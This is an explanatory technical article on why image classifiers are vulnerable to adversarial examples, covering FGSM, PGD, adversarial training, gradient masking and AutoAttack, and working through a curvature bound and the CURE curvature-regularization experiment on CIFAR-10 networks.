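# Curvature and local-linearity regularization as tests of why neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples

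## Adversarial examples and the geometric explanations

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set size limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the best-studied case, a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network give a wrong label, often with high confidence, to a photograph it had labelled correctly. Christian Szegedy and co-authors drew attention to the phenomenon in 2013, and researchers have disagreed about its cause ever since.

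One family of explanations for adversarial examples is geometric. A network's error rises and falls as the pixels of an image change, which can be pictured as a landscape around the image. Some researchers think networks are vulnerable because this landscape is too sharply curved. Experimenters test this claim with curvature and local-linearity regularization, which add a training penalty that reduces the curvature around each training image. They then measure whether the network has become harder to fool.

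### Perturbations, losses and two kinds of accuracy

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, while the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ as a vector. The perturbation radius ε is the limit on the size of δ. A radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm means that no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

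A perturbation radius is meaningful only for a stated norm. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ radius, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both radii for its public leaderboard of robust models, along with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These radii are meant to be small enough that no change within them alters the true label.

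The network outputs a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It is close to zero when p_y is close to 1, and it grows as p_y falls. With two classes, the prediction flips exactly when the loss passes log 2, about 0.69.

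Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and examines how the loss changes with the pixels. The input gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, and its norm measures how steep the loss is at that image. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, describes how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. Large eigenvalues of this matrix mean high loss curvature.

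Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, since the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find more errors. Reports of this figure should name the attack, the norm and the radius.

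### One step, many steps, and training on the result

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss L as a straight slope around the image x and takes the largest step that the ℓ∞ limit allows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

If the loss is linear in the input and each pixel can change by at most ε, the loss rises most when every pixel changes by the full ε in whichever direction raises it. Computing this attack takes one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and to 89.4% for a deeper "maxout" network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

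When the loss surface is curved, an attack needs to take smaller steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which often starts from a random point, repeatedly moves the input a fraction of ε along the sign of the gradient, clips the result to the permitted region and recomputes the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around a handful of images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does, but conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist.

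The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem over the weights θ:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer attacks each batch of images, which is the inner maximization, and then updates the weights on the attacked images with their original labels, which is the outer minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, weighting clean and attacked images equally, and had cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem and reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attack in their tests, which reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero. Every attack step needs another backward pass through the network, so ten steps make training take roughly ten times as much computation. This gives researchers a practical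 reason, as well as a scientific one, to look for a penalty that takes less computation.

### When the attack fails for the wrong reason

High robust accuracy can mean that few adversarial examples exist, or only that the attack could not find them. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist but gradient-based attacks fail to find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were broken by non-differentiable operations, randomness, or long chains of computation that made the gradient vanish or explode. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. PGD adversarial training was not among the seven.

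Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. One should be suspicious when

- a one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack;
- an attack without access to gradients does better than one with it;
- unlimited perturbations fail to fool the network every time;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius does not help the attacker.

They cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later argued more strongly that the five signs are not a conclusive test of defenses that inject random noise, although researchers had begun to treat them as one.

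The scale of the logits alone can cause gradient masking. When the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is almost 0, and floating-point rounding can make it exactly 0. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found a published CIFAR-10 defense for which the gradient was rounded to 0 at nearly every pixel. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions.

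A different form of masking matters more for the geometric question. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes networks whose loss surface, after training against a weak attack that takes little compute, is so convoluted that the gradient at an image is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. This could not happen if the loss were close to linear throughout the permitted region, because the gradient at the image would then predict the loss everywhere in it. Flattening the loss surface might therefore both make a network more robust and make measurements of its robustness more trustworthy, and an experiment has to separate the two effects.

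Croce and Hein's AutoAttack ensemble became the standard test because it needs no tuning for each new defense. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point found so far. The ensemble runs Auto-PGD once on the cross-entropy loss and once on a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. It adds FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

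Croce and Hein applied the AutoAttack ensemble to 49 published models without random components. It found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. Using varied attacks mattered, since one defense kept 89% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against the version with the logit ratio. RobustBench then adopted AutoAttack for its leaderboard, which excludes types of models that no standard attack evaluates reliably, such as randomized classifiers. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues invite attacks tailored to particular defenses, especially when the software warns that its result may be unreliable.

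*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark's 8/255 perturbations are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors can spot the attacked images. This objection matters for practical security. It matters less for the geometric explanations, which are about the classifier, because the classifier still gets the flagged images wrong.

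### Too linear or too curved

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples, contrary to early guesses that blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A single linear unit outputs the sum of each input times its weight. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the output by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, shifting one pixel value changes the output by about 0.03m on average, and shifting all 3,072 changes it by about 96m. If ε and m stay the same, the effect on the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

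The contributions add up because of the perturbation's direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and a maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. The argument is exact for a linear classifier. The one they trained to tell threes from sevens had 1.6% error, which FGSM raised to 99%. Curvature can't explain that increase, because a linear classifier has none.

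Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that modern deep networks are "too linear" to resist such perturbations, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Their main evidence was the success of FGSM. This shows that the gradient at an image often points towards an error, but not that the loss changes linearly along the way.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) tested this directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they are made up of many flat facets, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every facet that a line between two images crosses. If the linear account held literally, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same facet. The line between them crossed many facets, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The network could still be nearly linear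 if those facets had similar slopes, so the paper also compares gradients along the line. On average, these differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250%. This undercuts the claim that ordinary networks are close to linear over the distances of adversarial perturbations, but not the argument that a high-dimensional linear model is vulnerable.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) reach the opposite diagnosis in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They argue that a more linear loss around an image improves robustness, and that the loss of ordinary networks is not linear enough.

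The two accounts are compatible because they concern different properties of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the danger of slope, because a perfectly straight but steep loss can rise enough within the radius for the network to make an error. The later work describes the danger of curvature, because a loss that starts with a gentle slope can bend upwards and rise enough to cause an error too. A network may have both problems.

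### From correlation to intervention

The evidence that robust networks are flatter is fairly direct. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained networks and trained them for a few more passes on attacked images. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 test images, dropped sharply. The gap between accuracy under weak and strong attacks also narrowed, as expected on a less curved loss surface, where a single step finds nearly the worst point. At a radius of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the original network had 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but 0.2% against 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it had 61.0% and 56.9%.

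Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from linearity during adversarial training. Their local linearity measure γ is the largest gap, within the perturbation radius, between the true loss and the linear prediction from its gradient. Training with one or two PGD steps left γ on the order of 10, while four or more steps reduced it to the order of 0.1. So adversarial training flattens the loss surface only if the attack is strong enough.

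All of this evidence is correlational. Sotoudeh and Thakur, who saw up to five times fewer facets along a line in robustly trained networks, left open whether linearity contributes to robustness, results from it, or shares a third cause with it. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed what they call a synthesis approach, which trains a network for flatness and observes the effect on robustness, instead of training on attacked images and observing flatness. The penalty may still need a gradient or a loss value at a neighbouring point, since flatness is a property of a neighbourhood. But adversarial training lowers the loss at the attacked point, while a flatness penalty only discourages unexpected changes in the loss or its gradient there.

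If networks made flat by the penalty alone withstood strong attacks about as well as adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, and gradient masking were ruled out, flatness would count as sufficient for that robustness. If their robustness fell between that of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, flatness would explain part of the gain from adversarial training. If they became as flat as adversarially trained networks but stayed as fragile as before, flatness would seem to be a by-product of adversarial training and not a cause of robustness.

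Even if penalizing curvature makes networks robust, this does not show that robust networks must be flat, because there may be other ways to make a network robust. A single network that is robust and still strongly curved would refute that claim. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, particularly when every robust network in the comparison was trained with some version of the same method.

Every version of the experiment has a confound, because a penalty on curvature may also lower the slope of the loss, reduce the network's confidence or clean accuracy, or move the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted class changes. Robustness at a given image is the distance to that boundary. The slope and curvature of the loss may influence this distance, but they are separate quantities. Loss curvature also differs from boundary curvature, which is how much the boundary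 itself bends.

Rescaling the logits can flatten the loss without making a network more robust. Dividing all the logits by a large enough constant makes the loss almost the same everywhere, so its slope and curvature both approach zero, but the network makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. Ordinary training discourages this extreme because it would raise the loss on clean images, but a regularization penalty can push a network part of the way. Some researchers therefore use normalized curvature, the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient, so that a function does not count as flatter merely because it has become less steep.

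## How slope and curvature set the distance to an error

Penalizing curvature should make a network more robust only if lower curvature moves errors further from the input. The distance to the nearest error depends on how far the loss at the input is below the level at which the prediction flips, how steeply the loss rises from the input, and how quickly that slope increases. A short calculation connects these quantities and shows when lower curvature does not change the distance.

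### The worst case on a straight slope

Suppose the loss is exactly linear around an image x with gradient g. A perturbation δ then changes the loss by g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in that pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ limit the best choice is the FGSM step, which changes each pixel value by ε · sign(gᵢ) and so adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Over all d pixel values:

largest increase in loss = ε (|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

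The ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. On a linear loss, no attack under the same ℓ∞ limit can increase the loss more than FGSM does. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along g, and the largest increase is ε‖g‖₂.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an attack limited to size ε in the ℓp norm can raise a linear loss by at most ε times the ℓq norm of its gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. They use it to show that vulnerability grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs, if the weights start training at a size proportional to 1/√d. Network designers usually scale the weights this way to keep signals at a stable size from layer to layer. An older argument predicted growth in proportion to d because it held the average size of the weights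 fixed. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 × 32, so the predicted increase in vulnerability is sevenfold. They proved the √d growth for untrained networks, and in their experiments it persisted after training but weakened under stronger regularization.

The loss margin c is the amount by which the loss at x lies below log 2, the level at which a two-class prediction flips. If the loss is linear with gradient g, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that causes an error has size c/‖g‖₁. This size can be small even when the slope is slight. For a CIFAR-10 image whose loss starts at zero, a perturbation of size 8/255 can raise the loss to log 2 once the average absolute gradient exceeds about 0.007 per pixel value.

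With more than two classes, a loss of log 2 means that the correct class has probability one half, so it may still be the most probable class. An error requires a loss of at least log 2, but an error is certain only when the loss exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes (2.3 for ten classes).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient norms closely tracked vulnerability across their networks, and concluded that the linear term dominates in practice. But they warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size. The warning seems to apply to ordinary networks, because PGD fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues far more often than FGSM did at the same radius, which could not happen if the loss were linear.

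### Theorem 1 and its proof

The next approximation adds a quadratic term:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

Here r is the perturbation and H is the input Hessian. An eigenvector of H is a direction in which the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which the slope in that direction increases as one moves along it. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue, assumed non-negative, and u its eigenvector, scaled to length 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider a binary classifier and the smallest perturbation r\*, in ℓ2 length, that brings the quadratic approximation up to the threshold. Their Theorem 1 bounds its length from both sides:

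(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r\*‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1)

All norms here are ℓ2 norms. Both sides have the same form, with the full gradient norm on the left and only the part of the gradient along u on the right. Multiplying out the square roots gives an equivalent version that is easier to read and also works when ν is zero:

2c / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2νc)) ≤ ‖r\*‖ ≤ 2c / (|g·u| + √((g·u)² + 2νc))

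*Lower bound.* Let α be the length of r\*. Since r\* reaches the threshold, g·r\* + ½ r\*ᵀHr\* is at least c. The linear part g·r\* cannot exceed ‖g‖α, its value when r\* points along the gradient. The quadratic part cannot exceed ½να², its value when r\* points along the direction of greatest curvature. So ‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c. The left-hand side grows with α, so α is at least the positive solution of ½να² + ‖g‖α − c = 0.

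To prove the upper bound, it's enough to find one perturbation of that length that reaches the threshold, because no perturbation that reaches it is shorter than r\*. A step of length α along u, or along −u if the loss rises that way, raises the loss by α|g·u| + ½να², which equals c exactly when α is the upper bound.

The lower bound is the distance an attacker would need if the steepest slope and the greatest curvature lay in the same direction. When they do, the two bounds are equal and the distance is exact. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, against about 0.02 for two random directions. A cosine of 0.43 leaves a modest gap between the bounds when curvature is substantial. For example, with c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and ν = 4, the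 bounds are 0.50 and 0.61.

Only the largest eigenvalue appears in the theorem, because the attacker picks the direction. Flattening the loss in other directions changes neither bound. Negative eigenvalues, which mean that the slope decreases along a direction, do not help the attacker.

The theorem uses the ℓ2 norm, whereas most experiments use ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm of a vector of 3,072 numbers is between 1 and about 55 times its ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ2 distance bounds the ℓ∞ distance only loosely.

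### A worked example

Let the gradient lie along u, so that the distance is exact, and let c = 1.

| Gradient norm | Top eigenvalue ν | Distance to the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 40 | 0.22 |

The first four rows have the same slope at the image, and curvature alone reduces the distance to the error by a factor of five. The fifth row has no curvature, but its slope of 5 puts the error at the same distance as a slope of 1 with a curvature of 40.

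The example puts numbers on the two explanations of vulnerability, too much slope and too much curvature. Write D = c/‖g‖ for the distance that a straight slope would give, and K = ν/‖g‖ for the normalized curvature. When the gradient lies along u, the distance becomes

2D / (1 + √(1 + 2KD))

Goodfellow and colleagues focused on D, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues held D fixed and examined the effect of K. If KD is 0.1, curvature shortens the distance by about 5% and the linear account is nearly right. If KD is 4, curvature halves the distance. So a penalty that removes all curvature can increase the distance to D at most, and any further robustness has to come from a gentler slope or a larger loss margin.

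In the last row of the table, the gradient is zero, but the error is hardly further away than in the rows above. A gradient-based attack on that image has no direction to start in, although a perturbation of length 0.22 would succeed. This is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn about gradient masking alongside their theorem, whose bounds improve as the gradient shrinks.

The table uses a margin of c = 1 for convenience, although with the log-loss c cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies c, the gradient and the Hessian by the same constant and leaves the distance unchanged, so the table also holds for a margin of 0.5 with every slope and eigenvalue halved.

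### A straight boundary under a curved loss

Theorem 1 is a statement about the quadratic approximation, and the approximation can be poor. A linear classifier with two classes shows how poor. It computes a score w·x and gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Its decision boundary is the set of points where w·x = 0, which is a perfectly flat plane at distance w·x/‖w‖ from the image. Differentiating the logistic loss −log p gives

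gradient: −(1 − p) w

Hessian: p(1 − p) wwᵀ

The loss is curved even though the boundary is flat. Its Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖², and the corresponding eigenvector and the gradient both point along w. The two bounds of Theorem 1 therefore coincide, which is the theorem's best case.

Suppose an image has w·x = 2 and ‖w‖ = 1. Tripling w triples the score of every input, so the classifier's decisions stay the same and the boundary doesn't move.

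| At the image | w | 3w |
|---|---|---|
| True distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.881 | 0.998 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.119 | 0.0074 |
| Top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Distance predicted from slope alone | 4.75 | 93 |
| Distance predicted by Theorem 1 | 2.34 | 7.56 |

Tripling w lowers the slope sixteenfold and the curvature about fivefold, but the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. With the smaller weights, Theorem 1 estimates the distance fairly well, and far better than the slope alone does. With the larger weights, its estimate is nearly four times too long, because the loss is almost flat around a confidently classified image and rises further out, where a second-order approximation made at the image doesn't capture the rise.

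This is the reverse of dividing the logits by a constant, which flattens the loss by making the network less confident. Raising confidence can also lower the slope and curvature at an image, and neither change moves the boundary. Normalized curvature, which equals p‖w‖ here, instead rises from 0.88 to 2.99.

Boundary curvature needs a definition of its own. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, start from F, the difference between the logits of two classes, so that the boundary is the surface F = 0. At a boundary point z, in a direction v that runs along the surface, the curvature is

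κ(z, v) = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖)

where H_F is the Hessian of F. For a linear classifier H_F is zero, and so is κ. Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales H_F and ∇F equally and leaves κ unchanged, as it should, because the surface has not moved. Loss curvature lacks this property. The two are also measurements at different places, since boundary curvature describes a point on the boundary and loss curvature usually describes the image itself.

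Fawzi and colleagues measured κ at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and curved noticeably in a few, which were largely the same across images. They collected 200 of these directions. In one of the networks, the component of a typical adversarial perturbation within these directions had 0.64 of the perturbation's length, compared with 0.25 for random noise. That network was also much more sensitive to noise within these directions than outside them.

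That links boundary curvature to vulnerability, but κ affects how quickly the boundary recedes in directions other than the one to its nearest point. It does not set the distance to that point, since a flat boundary can be at any distance. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured both. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that causes an error, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In an ordinary network, perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.25 cut accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9% along the first direction and to 10.5% along the tenth. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp, isolated protrusions of the boundary.

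Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, in line with what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen in cross-sections. For perturbations of the same length, 0.25, along the first direction, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 90.8% on clean images. The flattening was greatest in the directions where the boundary lies closest and smaller in random ones. Distance and flatness changed together under the same training, so this comparison can't show whether one causes the other.

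### Two sources of loss curvature

The linear classifier has a curved loss only because the softmax function and the logarithm are curved. A deep network has a second source, the bending of its logits. The chain rule separates the two. Write zₖ for the logit of class k, pₖ for its probability, and yₖ for 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the logits. Then

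H = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

where diag(p) is a diagonal matrix of the probabilities. Because J appears twice in the first term, doubling the slopes of the logits at fixed probabilities quadruples that term. The second term contains the Hessians of the logits themselves, and it vanishes if the logits are linear in the input.

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues use a compact form of this split to interpret their surprising finding that a penalty on the slope alone also lowered the loss Hessian. They conjecture that the penalty works through the first term. If so, a drop in measured curvature need not mean that a network has become more linear. The same dependence may help explain the close match that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found between gradient norms and vulnerability. Networks with steeper logits would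 tend to have a steeper and more curved loss, so the gradient norm could predict vulnerability well even where the loss is far from linear.

The weights pₖ − yₖ in the second term are the errors in the predicted probabilities, and they all approach zero when the network is confident and correct. The loss of such a network is nearly flat at the image itself, even if its logits bend sharply. As a perturbation lowers the confidence, the weights grow and the bending of the logits contributes more to the curvature of the loss.

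The first term also explains why the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature are often close, which makes the bounds of Theorem 1 tight. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) analysed networks for which only the first term exists. They proved that when the predicted class has probability close to 1 and there are many classes, the Hessian has approximately one non-zero eigenvalue, with an eigenvector almost parallel to the gradient. This is because, when there are C classes and the other classes share the remaining probability equally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ is about C times as large as any other. Its eigenvector is the direction that lowers the predicted logit relative to all the others, which is also the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

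Singla and colleagues tested whether curvature changes the maps that researchers use to show which pixels mattered for a prediction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, adding the Hessian changed the maps little when the network was confident and a lot when it was not. This agrees with the theorem, but it tests the alignment only indirectly.

### Why researchers measure curvature over a finite step

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers are piecewise linear, so within each facet the logits are linear functions of the pixels and every ∇²zₖ is zero. The second derivative does not exist on the boundaries between facets, but these have zero volume, so an image almost never lies on one. The second term of the split is therefore zero at almost every image for any ReLU network, no matter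 how much its slopes vary between facets.

Only the softmax term remains. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves in its appendix that the rank of this term is at most the number of classes, so for CIFAR-10 at most ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero. None can be negative, so the loss of a ReLU network is convex inside each facet. The loss as a whole is still not convex, because the slope can change in either direction at a crease.

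An exact Hessian thus misses most of what people mean when they call a network's loss surface curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compare the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance h away in a direction z:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

This takes two gradient computations and doesn't require the full matrix, which has more than nine million entries even for a CIFAR-10 image. They argue that h should stay finite because an attacker moves a finite distance, so gradient changes over that distance matter, while those at a single point may not. Their CURE penalty uses the same difference of gradients.

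However, the measured curvature depends on the step h. For example, suppose a one-dimensional loss has slope 1 for the first 0.01 units beyond the image and slope 3 after that. The measured curvature is 0 with h = 0.005, 100 with h = 0.02, and 2 with h = 1. All three values are correct, but results from experiments with different steps are not comparable. A sensible h is on the scale of the perturbations that the attacker can make.

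Estimates of boundary curvature face the same difficulty, because a ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that finite-difference estimates implicitly replace this surface with a smooth approximation. Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with exponential linear units, which have well-defined second derivatives, and saw little effect on accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues used softplus units, log(1 + exp(βx))/β, with β = 1,000 in their baseline network. These are smooth but nearly indistinguishable from ReLUs. Both replacements allow curvature to be calculated exactly, but for a slightly different network from the one most people use.

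The local linearity measure γ of Qin and colleagues is defined over a finite distance and requires no second derivatives. Under certain approximations, it also bounds the contribution of the slope. The linear classifier shows how much the distance matters. Tripling w made the loss about five times less curved at the image. But over the full distance of 2 to the boundary, the slope's average rate of increase rose from 0.19 to 0.75, and γ over an ℓ2 radius of 2 rose from 0.33 to 0.68.

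## Penalizing curvature: the CURE experiment

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and DeepMind, ran the first direct test of the curvature explanation in the paper that contains Theorem 1, which was released in 2018 and published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. Earlier researchers had penalized the slope of the loss, but the team judged that this work either had not shown significant robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively. They penalized curvature instead, using a method they named curvature regularization (CURE), and compared the result with adversarial training.

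### What adversarial fine-tuning changed

The test grew out of the team's observation that a short period of extra training on attacked images makes the loss of a normally trained network less curved. The network was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and the extra training lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and 10 epochs on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The team preferred this adversarial fine-tuning to adversarial training from scratch because it isolates the effect of the attacked images from other changes during a full training run. They generated the attacked images with DeepFool, an earlier attack by three of the same researchers, which treats the network as linear, steps to where the decision boundary would then lie, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

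Fine-tuning greatly shrank the eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted the original CIFAR-10 network's 3,072 eigenvalues on an axis from −2 to 4, although only a few were large. After fine-tuning, the eigenvalues fit on an axis from −0.04 to 0.06. Fine-tuning also aligned the gradient more closely with the top eigenvector, raising their average cosine from 0.43 to 0.90. A cosine of 0.43 puts 18% of the gradient's squared length along that eigenvector, and a cosine of 0.90 puts 81% there.

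Besides FGSM and 20-step PGD, the team ran two attacks of intermediate strength against both networks at 4/255:

| Attack | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The fine-tuned network's accuracy under FGSM is within about four percentage points of its accuracy under 20-step PGD, as one would expect on a nearly linear loss surface. The team call this somewhat paradoxical, since the fine-tuned network is more robust and yet "easier to fool", meaning that a simple attack works nearly as well as a complex one.

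### From the Hessian to a difference of two gradients

To build the penalty, the team started from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian,

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²

which equals the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix, the sum of the squares of all its entries. Squaring concentrates the penalty on the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 4 contributes 16 to the sum, while one of 0.1 contributes 0.01. It also penalizes negative eigenvalues, although an attacker gains nothing from these under Theorem 1.

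Computing every eigenvalue at every training step would take far too long, so the derivation replaces the sum with an average over random directions. Let z be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and write it as a combination a₁u₁ + … + a_d u_d of the eigenvectors. Multiplying by H stretches each part by its eigenvalue, which gives

‖Hz‖² = λ₁²a₁² + … + λ_d²a_d²

Each aᵢ² averages 1, so the average of ‖Hz‖² over many random z is exactly the sum of the squared eigenvalues. With the finite difference of gradients in place of Hz, the penalty becomes the average of

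‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h²

Every random direction still takes another backward pass through the network, and most directions have almost no curvature to remove. A single random direction also gives a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times the true value if one eigenvalue dominates.

CURE therefore uses one direction per image, chosen because it is likely to be highly curved. Earlier work had found high curvature along the gradient, and the alignment that the team measured pointed the same way. Since they planned to test against ℓ∞ attacks, they took the sign of the gradient and scaled it to length 1:

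z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

The plain gradient direction gave almost identical results. Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus a fixed weight times

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

with the factor 1/h² absorbed into the weight.

The team applied this penalty for 20 epochs to two normally trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-28×10, which is deeper and has many more units per layer. The penalty weight was 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for the WideResNet. The step h grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed constant, so the penalty was phased in from zero. With h at 1.5, a weight of 4 on the difference of gradients amounts to a weight of 9 on the estimate of ‖Hz‖².

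The relative size of that step depends on the scale of the pixel values. Since z has length 1, a step of 1.5 changes each of the 3,072 values of an image by 1.5/√3,072, or about 0.027. The paper describes pixel values as running from 0 to 255, which would make the step about 300 times smaller than the radius of 8 used in the tests. On a scale of 0 to 1, the step would be about 6.9/255, just short of the test radius of 8/255. The networks probably received values from 0 to 1, since the paper's argument that h should match the distances over which an attacker moves makes sense only on that scale.

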